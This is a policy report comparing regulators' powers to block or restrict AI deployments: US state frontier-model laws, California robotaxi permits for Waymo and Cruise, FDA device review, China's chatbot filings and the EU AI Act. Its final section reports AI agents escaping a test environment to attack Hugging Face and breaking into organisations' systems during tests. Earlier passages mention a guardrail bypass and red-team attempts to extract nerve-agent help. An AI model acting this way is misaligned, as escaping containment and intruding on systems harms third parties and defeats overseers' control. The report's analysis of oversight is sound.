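# Regulators' power to refuse AI deployment plans that fail a legal test

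## What it means for a regulator to refuse a deployment plan

Some laws let a regulator stop a company from selling or using a product if the company's plan fails a test set in statute. For example, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States unless it shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Regulators already have this kind of power over artificial intelligence in a few fields, such as driverless cars and medical software in the United States and public chatbots in China, and the European Union's AI Act contains a version of it. But as of December 2026, no US statute gives any official this power over general-purpose models, the systems behind products like ChatGPT and Claude.

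Federal policy towards those models relies on voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give government agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none had become law when the lawyer Jonathan Tam surveyed them in November (*United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

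In this report, a deployment plan is the description a developer files, or would have to file, of an AI system, its intended use, its risks and its safeguards. A refusal power, or veto, is the legal authority to stop that plan from going ahead. The statutory test is the standard the law requires the plan to meet.

### One plan, from filing to appeal

No US regulator runs this procedure for general-purpose models, so the plan below and its numbers are hypothetical. Several of the plan's steps come from *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing the most capable AI models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The paper is about "approval regulation", under which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that show it is safe.

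Suppose a developer has trained a model that can write software and answer expert questions in chemistry, and wants to sell access to the public. Suppose also that the law forbids release unless the regulator finds no unreasonable risk that the model will contribute to an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. (The thresholds come from California's definition of "catastrophic risk". The prohibition does not.)

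Under *Certified Safe*, the process would start with an authorisation before training, long before the developer files a deployment plan. During training, the regulator and the developer would draw up a list of requirements and agree on an experiment for each. One reason to start this early is that a finished model can be stolen. It amounts to a single computer file, and whoever copies that file has the model, even if the developer never releases it.

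Staff next check that the file contains everything the law lists, and send it back if it does not. They do not yet assess whether the model is dangerous, but this completeness check matters because a regulator's deadline often starts to run only once the file is complete.

Next, the regulator's engineers, or a laboratory it hires, evaluate the developer's claims. If they make 500 attempts to get the model to help with a nerve agent, for example, the safeguards might stop all but 12. The chemists on the panel might then disagree about whether any of those 12 answers would help a real attacker.

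An official now has to apply the test to those facts and decide whether a leak rate of 2.4% leaves an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. That depends partly on how many people will try to misuse the model and how skilled they are, which nobody involved knows. The outcome therefore depends on the burden of proof, the rule about which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. With the same twelve answers as evidence, the plan fails if the developer has to show that the model is safe enough and passes if the regulator has to show that it is too dangerous.

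The official can approve the plan, refuse it, or approve it on condition that the developer changes or limits it, which is called conditional approval. Here the condition might be that only vetted laboratories get the chemistry functions until the safeguards improve. The developer might also expect a refusal and withdraw the plan, which would not count toward the refusal rate, the share of filed plans that the regulator formally rejects. If the deadline passes without a decision, the outcome depends on the default rule, which is whatever the law provides for that case. The 1938 US drug law gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug, after which the maker could sell it. *Certified Safe* reports that Congress lengthened the period to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

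A developer whose plan is refused can appeal to a more senior official, a tribunal or a court, depending on the statute. A court will look at whether the regulator applied the right test and had a reasonable basis for its answer, but will not normally repeat the 500 attempts. Some laws give people who fear the model no way to appeal against an approval.

### Powers that resemble each other

The imaginary law makes it illegal to release a model until the regulator approves. Many laws only let the regulator act after launch, by ordering that a product be restricted, suspended, withdrawn or recalled. The difference is mostly in who bears the burden of delay. When approval is required first, the developer loses sales for each month the regulator takes to decide, whereas a developer that needs no approval can keep selling while the regulator notices a problem, gathers evidence and drafts an order.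 Withdrawal and recall are also harder for AI, because a developer that has published its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) cannot take back the copies on other people's machines.

In June 2026, the United States acted against an AI model after its launch. According to Sexton (2026) in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, an export control directive effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 after another company reported a way around the model's guardrails. Sexton objects that the order was not based on any systematic evaluation, and that a rival model with similar capabilities faced nothing comparable.

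A second distinction is between procedural review and a substantive test. Procedural review requires a plan's effects to be studied and disclosed but leaves the regulator free to approve a harmful plan. The classic example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental impact statements. A substantive test sets a standard for outcomes, such as safety, and can require the regulator to refuse a plan. Under procedural review, the developer in the example would publish its twelve failures and then release the model. Publication can embarrass a company into fixing problems, and the admissions can help anyone who later sues, but the decision stays with people who may prefer to go ahead.

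Even a substantive test may leave the regulator some discretion. If the statute provides that the regulator *may* refuse a plan that fails, an official can find the model too dangerous and still approve it for the sake of jobs or competition with China. If the regulator *must* refuse, a finding that the plan fails decides the outcome, and opponents of the plan have a definite claim to take to court. By Sexton's account, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would allow but not require the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model after a warning of imminent catastrophe. A duty to refuse, however, shifts the pressure to the finding itself, and an official who does not want to refuse can find that the plan passes.

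### Disclosure and fines in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. (Tam notes that Connecticut has a narrower law about internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.) None of the three lets an official or a court stop a release because the model is unsafe.

They share most of their wording. Each defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document setting out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. If the imaginary developer had found the twelve leaked answers itself,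 they might appear in that summary on the day the model goes on sale, but no official has to read it first. The framework must cover how the developer weighs its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but the developer still makes that decision.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, carries the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only the Attorney General may sue for a civil penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation. Violations include a missing document, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, an unreported incident, and a breach of the developer's own framework. The last is the closest to a safety rule, because a developer breaks the law if it promises not to release a model above some danger threshold and then releases one. But the developer chooses the threshold and may change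 it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For the smallest company in the top category, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The statute provides for an injunction only when an employee seeks one after suffering retaliation for reporting a danger.

New York came closer to a refusal power, then moved away from it. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That was a substantive test, but no regulator would have applied it before release. The text Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December still let the Attorney General seek injunctions, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to JD Supra. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that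 brought the act closer to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither the bar on dangerous releases nor the injunction, and it caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

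The new text gives the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services no authority to refuse a model, although one clause resembles a licence requirement. Under that clause, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its significant owners and three contacts. A developer that fills in the form correctly and pays its share of the office's costs has met the requirement, whatever its model can do. In the terms of the imaginary plan, this is a completeness check with no evaluation after it. A developer that never files risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office can make rules and may consider further reporting and publication requirements.

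Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first law to make large developers pay for an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the text than the signed act, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer would get access to unredacted documents from 2028 (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor would report on whether the developer had substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, and the developer would publish the report with redactions. Because the audit covers compliance, a dangerous model could pass if the developer did what its framework promised. A bad report could help the Attorney General, who according to Latham & Watkins is the only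 person who can enforce the act, win penalties on the same scale as New York's, but it would not hold up a release. The bill also copies New York's disclosure statement, with the same $1,000 a day.

All three texts leave remedies under other laws intact. A court might therefore halt a release under a general statute, such as a consumer protection law, but it would apply that statute's test and would need a case that fits it.

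*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed while milder ones, closer to what companies already did, had passed. California's earlier SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived that requirement.

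Disclosure rules alone cannot stop a developer from reporting a danger accurately and releasing the model anyway, but there is a serious case for going no further. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A detailed test written this year could well be obsolete next year. A legislature can avoid that by writing the test in general words such as "unreasonable risk", but then somebody has to work out what the words require of a particular model. *Certified Safe* lists that work among the main obstacles to its own scheme, which would need a list of requirements that guarantee a model is ready and reliable experiments for each.

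### Five questions to ask of any refusal power

1. What triggers review? It may be a type of product, an amount of computing power, a particular use or an accident. Definitions matter a great deal here. In the three state laws, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company that runs a powerful model only on its own premises has not deployed it. A regulator cannot refuse a plan that nobody has to file.

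2. What does the test ask? It may ask for complete paperwork, for safety, or for benefits that outweigh the risks. The FDA's test covers whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe.

3. Who bears the burden? The twelve leaked answers sink the plan or save it depending on this rule alone, and it matters most where the science is weakest.

4. What does silence mean? If the plan goes ahead when the deadline passes, a regulator with too few staff approves things by accident. If the plan stays blocked, the same shortage works as a ban.

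5. Who can override? Courts, ministers and legislatures can all undo a refusal, and some of them can undo an approval. Sexton, who wants mandatory review, worries that giving the decision to an executive agency would let a White House block or clear models for reasons other than safety.

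## Permission before launch: driverless cars, medical software and chatbots in China

California's system for driverless cars is the easiest to follow of those that already require an official's permission before launch, because the state's agencies publish their decisions and have twice cut back a company's service after an incident.

### Driverless cars in California

In California, a robotaxi company needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run its cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel, and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers.

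The California DMV's review starts when a maker wants to move from testing to deployment, which means any driving on public roads outside a testing programme. The department's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules, adopted in April 2026, require the maker to describe its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicles are safe enough. The safety case must cover the AI, cybersecurity and day-to-day operation. The maker also defines the "operational design domain" (the places, road types, speeds and weather in which the cars can drive) and submits a year of crash reports and a record of the times its cars got stuck. An ordinary-sized vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles before driverless commercial service and a heavy truck needs a million, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Someone at the company signs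 the documents under penalty of perjury, and the fee is $3,275.

To pass, the maker's testing must "satisfy the department" that the cars do not pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury", so the burden of proof is on the maker. The "unreasonable risk" wording is new. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024) gives the earlier test as whether the cars "are safe to operate on public roads", and the Vehicle Code, which a bill on LegiScan restates, also refers to cars that are safe. The two versions may mean much the same thing, since no car is free of risk. Covington notes that the new rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so they set no maximum crash rate.

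The DMV must approve an application that passes the legal test. The rules permit it to refuse one if it finds an unreasonable risk, but do not expressly require it to. Still, an official who finds such a risk can hardly be "satisfied" that the risk is absent.

A maker may not deploy a car until the DMV approves its application, even if the DMV is slow. The department has 30 business days to say whether an application is complete and 30 more to send it back for corrections. An application that the maker never completes or corrects expires after a year. For cars with no driver, the department must also wait until 30 days after a public notice before giving approval.

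If the California DMV refuses a manufacturer, the company can request a hearing within 60 days before the department's director or an officer the director picks from its staff. The DMV's rules offer no such hearing to anyone who objects to an approval. Cities get a letter from the company listing the roads its cars will use.

A maker has to apply again before it adds new territory, a new type of road or a new vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. It does not have to apply again for a new version of the driving software, even one that changes when the car brakes. Instead, it certifies that it will update the software as safety requires.

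The CPUC's review is much narrower. A company that wants to carry paying passengers in driverless cars must write a passenger safety plan explaining how riders will find and leave the right car, how they can reach a person for help, and what the company will do if someone hostile approaches. The commissioners vote on a company's first application. When the company later expands, staff check whether the revised plan meets requirements the commission set in 2020.

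### Waymo's expansion requests

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, went through this process in 2024. The DMV approved its expansion into parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula on 11 January, and Waymo filed its revised passenger plan eight days later. Five bodies, including San Mateo County and the Los Angeles transport department, protested, while 81 organisations and individuals wrote in support. The protesters wanted evidentiary hearings, more data and more say for cities.

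CPUC staff rejected every protest as improper. They wrote that the only issue before them was whether the passenger plan met the commission's requirements, and that the commission's rules do not allow protests based on policy. They approved the plan on 1 March, 42 days after Waymo filed it. Protesters could ask the commissioners to review the decision, but the approval stayed in force during any review, and the commissioners upheld it in June.

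Waymo's next big expansion, which covered more of Northern and Southern California, took 198 days to approve. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled robotaxis could block its trolley tracks, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. CPUC staff replied that road safety was a matter for the DMV. That may be a correct reading of the law, but it leaves the transit agency with nowhere to take its objection, because the DMV's procedure doesn't give it a hearing either.

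Staff paused to ask Waymo how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protected riders during a major disruption. They approved the plan on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV had cleared the same territory. Waymo took two of those months to file. For the rest, it could not sell rides there, although no regulator had refused it permission. The CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, which runs to February 2026, shows no refusals.

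### Cruise in 2023

California's agencies have used their powers more forcefully after launch. On the night of 2 October 2023, a vehicle struck a pedestrian at a San Francisco crossing, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

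The next day Cruise met DMV officials and showed them video that ended at the first stop. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), the company did not mention that the car had moved again. The department learned this from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect, leaving only the permit for testing with a safety driver.

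The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds for the suspension. The department found that Cruise's cars were unsafe for public operation and dangerous enough to require immediate action. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information to officials, and that the company's omission had created an unreasonable risk because the department could not evaluate the cars properly if Cruise held back evidence. Any regulator that relies on a developer's own data has this problem, and California addresses it by making misleading the regulator a reason to lose the permit.

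The order also shows that the burden of proof can fall on the company after an accident. The DMV wrote that Cruise's test cars "may lack the ability" to deal with a pedestrian safely, and that letting them continue posed an unreasonable risk until it could decide whether they did. This serious doubt was enough to stop the cars, and Cruise had to remove it before they could return.

The CPUC's permission lapsed along with the DMV's. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft published in September, explains that its authorisation is suspended automatically whenever the DMV suspends or revokes a permit. It was less clear how a company could regain that authorisation, and the commissioners settled part of this question on 3 December 2026. According to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026), a company can now regain its CPUC permit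 once the DMV reinstates its DMV permit, unless the CPUC has a passenger safety issue to resolve.

Cruise also paid the CPUC $112,500 for withholding information, the legal maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days (Claims Journal, 2024). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, collected another $1.5 million (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). Both penalties were small compared with the loss of Cruise's permits, after which the company stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide.

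NHTSA could not have refused Cruise a permit, because federal law does not require one. A maker certifies that its own vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can then sell it. NHTSA can investigate afterwards, press for a recall and impose penalties. A maker needs an exemption from NHTSA before selling a vehicle only if the design departs from the standards, as some cars without a steering wheel or pedals do. California requires the maker's federal certificate as part of its permit application, and also reviews the application before launch, which federal law does not require.

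### Waymo's freeway ban in 2026

In 2023 the California DMV stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars. The April 2026 rules allowed it to impose narrower restrictions. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes these as limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The DMV can also order a company to put a safety driver back in the car.

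The department used these powers on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. A DMV spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

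Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. So the DMV had a record of a failed fix as well as two alarming incidents. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction. The ban will last until Waymo shows its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company can still drive on city streets, and it also chose to suspend freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

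The DMV must ordinarily give 30 days' notice before it suspends or restricts a permit. If the company requests a hearing and the DMV has not held it and ruled by the end of that period, the order does not take effect until it has. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", however, the order takes effect at once. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but the cars stay off the road in the meantime.

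### Medical software at the FDA

In the United States, AI software needs the FDA's permission if it is a medical device, which depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A program sold to find strokes on brain scans is a device, but a general chatbot may answer questions about stroke symptoms without review as long as the company does not market it for diagnosis or treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) says the agency regulates only a subset of AI applications in health care.

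A medical device that needs FDA review can reach the market through 510(k) clearance, De Novo or premarket approval. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. The maker has to show with scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, which is close to what the agency requires for a new drug. De Novo is for low- or moderate-risk devices with nothing comparable on the market. The rest normally go through 510(k).

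In a 510(k) application, the maker compares its product with a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device is "substantially equivalent" if it has the same intended use and the same technology as the predicate. A device with the same intended use but different technology also qualifies if it raises no new kinds of safety question and the maker uses data to show that it is as safe and effective. The maker of the stroke program would choose an older stroke program as its predicate, and might run both on scans that specialists have already read, or compare their published results on such scans.

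For clearance, the FDA examines evidence comparing a new program with an older one. If nobody ever checked whether patients did better in hospitals that used the older program, the new one can reach the market without that check too. A cleared device can also serve as the predicate, or point of comparison, for a later one, so a series of small differences can lead to a device very different from the one the agency first studied. The US Supreme Court noted this limitation in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), describing the process as focused on equivalence, not safety.

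There is a reasonable case for this approach when a type of product is well understood. A full trial of each new version is expensive and may reveal little, and hospitals go on using the older, perhaps worse program during the trial. The argument is weaker for AI than for products such as surgical clamps, because two programs with the same purpose and similar average accuracy may fail on quite different patients.

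Of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's public list in July 2025, 1,195, or 96%, had come through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The list had grown to 1,614 by its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs, and the FDA warns that it is not complete. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* found that as of September none of the devices used generative AI or a large language model. The FDA has published a discussion paper on how it should evaluate such products before they go on sale.

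A maker may not sell its device until the FDA answers, so a delay prevents a launch, as it does in California. If the agency finds that a device is not substantially equivalent, the maker can look for a better predicate or take one of the other two routes. It can also ask more senior officials to review the decision, and eventually go to court.

A developer can improve an AI program every few months by training it on new data, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. Congress addressed this in 2022 by authorizing the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan". IntuitionLabs dates the agency's current guidance on these plans to August 2025.

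The maker submits the plan with its original application, listing the changes it expects to make, explaining how it will develop and test each one, and assessing the risks. The maker of the stroke program, for example, might propose to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, and to release the new version only if it still finds at least 92% of strokes on a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release every version that meets those terms without asking again. It would need a new application to release a version that finds only 91% of strokes, or one that starts to look for tumours.

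In effect, the FDA approves the test in advance and leaves the company to run it. This is stricter than California's treatment of driving software, where the DMV sets no pass mark for each update. But a badly chosen test set will keep passing bad versions until someone notices. To guard against drift, Congress lets later applicants use as a predicate only the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one changed under the maker's plan.

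### Public chatbots in China

China's rules for chatbots come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a general-purpose chatbot clearly could, must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

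On paper, this filing requirement looks less like a veto than California's permit does. The earlier algorithm rules, to which the Measures refer, let a company file up to ten working days after it launches. The CAC's power to refuse comes more from how it applies the rules than from their text, because it has treated acceptance of a filing as a condition of launch. The search company Baidu, for example, offered its chatbot Ernie Bot to selected users for months and opened it to everyone on 31 August 2023, after it had received official clearance.

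*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in early 2024, sets out the details of the test. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and draws a sample of 1,000, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The developer also builds a bank of questions that the model should decline, and the model must decline at least 95% of a sample from it. The model may decline no more than 5% of a separate set of legitimate questions, so that it can't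 pass by refusing everything.

These standards are much more definite than "unreasonable risk", and a developer can check its model against them before filing. But a pass rate gives every failure the same weight. The hypothetical model in the previous section would meet a 95% standard because it declined 97.6% of the time, even though it gave answers about a nerve agent in 12 of 500 attempts.

Critics object mainly to what the test covers. The first group of risks includes incitement to subvert state power and damage to the country's image, so a chatbot that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests frankly would risk failing. The test is not purely political, because most of its 31 headings cover matters that regulators elsewhere also care about, such as discrimination, privacy and trade secrets. But none is specifically about help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the dangers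 that American bills on frontier models mostly address. Chinese approval is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe in the sense that lawmakers in California or New York mean.

The developer tests the model and files the results with its local CAC office, and officials also test it with their own questions. The Measures set no deadline for this review, and the service remains unapproved until the office answers, so delay favours the regulator. Chinese law allows companies to challenge administrative decisions, but a company that will need the same office's approval for its next model has good reason not to.

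The CAC counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It names the services that pass but not those that fail, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. The limited evidence available comes from companies. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed at the first attempt for unclear reasons. The company asked its competitors what to change, guessed at the rest, and passed at the second attempt after several months.

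## What the European Union can block, and at what stage

The European Union lets developers open a chatbot to the public without prior approval, which China requires. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will let an outside body stop some specialised systems before launch. For general-purpose models, the Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers to use once a model is on the market. A separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets national privacy regulators halt a service that mishandles personal data, and Italy's regulator has used it against ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

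### High-risk systems before launch

The AI Act's pre-launch checks apply to systems it calls high-risk. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The others have a use listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

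Before selling such a system, its provider (roughly, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must show that it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, accuracy and human oversight. Under *Article 43* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, the provider assesses compliance itself in every area on the list except biometrics. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would check its own documents, sign a declaration that the software complies and register the software in an EU database. No official has to read the documents before the software goes on sale.

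A biometric system, such as face recognition software, may need a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national authorities have designated to assess products. A provider that has fully applied the EU's official technical standards may assess its own system instead. It must use a notified body if no standards exist or if it has followed them only in part, so outside review may become less common as standards organisations finish their work. If the customers are police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator takes the notified body's place.

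The notified body that assesses an AI system has real power to refuse it a certificate. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the provider files its technical documentation and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. The body can demand more evidence, and can run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can examine the trained model itself only on a reasoned request, after every other reasonable means of checking the system has failed. It must issue the certificate if the system meets the requirements, and otherwise must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

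Annex VII sets no deadline for the decision, and a provider that needs a certificate cannot sell without one, so the launch must wait until the assessor decides. The Act gives the provider a right of appeal. The provider also chooses its assessor, and private certifiers have missed serious faults in other products, such as breast implants. According to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, the Commission itself will assess systems that need third-party review and fall under the supervision of its AI Office. Those are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or that run inside the largest online platforms.

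None of these high-risk checks applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider can generally keep selling a system that was on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives providers a reason to launch early, although few AI products stay the same for long.

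Police already need permission to use live face recognition in public places. The Act forbids them to identify people there remotely and in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. According to *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, each use requires prior authorisation, and the force must also have assessed the effects on fundamental rights and registered the system. *Prohibited AI Practices*, a guide to the Act, adds that in an emergency police can start first and ask within 24 hours, but must stop and delete the data if the answer is no. As with a search warrant, a court or an independent authority decides whether police may run the system in a particular case, without deciding whether the product is good enough to sell.

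Companies also need approval to test an unfinished high-risk system on the public. They submit a test plan to a national regulator. Although a lack of response can block a certificate under the Act, a test plan counts as approved if the regulator does not answer within 30 days, unless national law rules out approval by silence.

The EU's newest restriction, in force since 2 December 2026, bars providers from selling an AI system that predictably generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The provider assesses its own safeguards first, and a regulator can dispute that assessment only after the product is released.

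### General-purpose models: from questions to recall

A company can release a new general-purpose model in the EU without anyone's approval. The makers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. These risks include cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical or biological attacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

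The AI Office usually begins enforcement by asking questions. If it heard about the first section's hypothetical model and its twelve leaked answers about a nerve agent, it could talk informally with the developer, or the Commission could formally request documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a false, incomplete or misleading reply.

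If the documents do not show whether the developer has complied, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

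If the evaluation confirms that the chemistry answers could help an attacker, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer might offer to limit the chemistry functions to vetted laboratories. The Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. This would in effect be a conditional approval, reached after the model had gone on sale.

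The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings, hear its reply, and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, ignoring a request for information, refusing access for an evaluation, or failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.

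### Can a provider decline a "request"?

Article 93 is worded more weakly than the Act's rules for AI systems, the finished products built on models. Under Article 79, if an AI system breaks the rules, the national regulator must *require* the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not, the regulator must prohibit or restrict the system. Under Article 93, the Commission can *request* the same measures from a model's provider, but the article does not provide for the Commission to remove the model if the provider fails to act.

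A provider can refuse a request, but it risks a fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. The risk of a fine that large makes a request close to an order for any company that wants to keep doing business in Europe. The threat is weaker against a company with little revenue or no European assets to collect from.

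The provider also has some control over timing, because it can keep its model on sale while the Commission builds a case, then ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review the fine. The court can cancel, reduce or increase it. California's emergency order against Waymo, by contrast, took effect at once. It is also unclear whether the Commission can add a penalty for each day of refusal. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, but grants only the power to impose fines. The Commission could perhaps fine the provider again for continuing to refuse, but it has not yet tried.

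Read literally, Article 93 also requires the Commission to have more evidence to request mitigation measures than to request a recall. It can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, whereas restriction, withdrawal and recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably resist that reading, because EU law generally requires regulators to choose the least restrictive measure that works. An evaluation would therefore be a sensible first step even towards a recall.

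The Commission may have stronger powers over the products that the model companies sell directly. ChatGPT is an AI system that OpenAI builds on its own models, so the AI Office supervises it. The Omnibus gives the office the powers of an ordinary product regulator over such systems, including the power to order corrective measures under EU product law. The office could use these powers against ChatGPT only if it found that ChatGPT broke a rule for AI systems, such as a prohibition or a transparency duty. The duty to reduce systemic risks would not count, because it applies to models.

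### The AI Office's record since August 2026

Before its formal powers began, the AI Office spent a year in informal talks with model developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) calls these talks the Office's "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where talks are not enough. Two incidents made that position harder to defend. In mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

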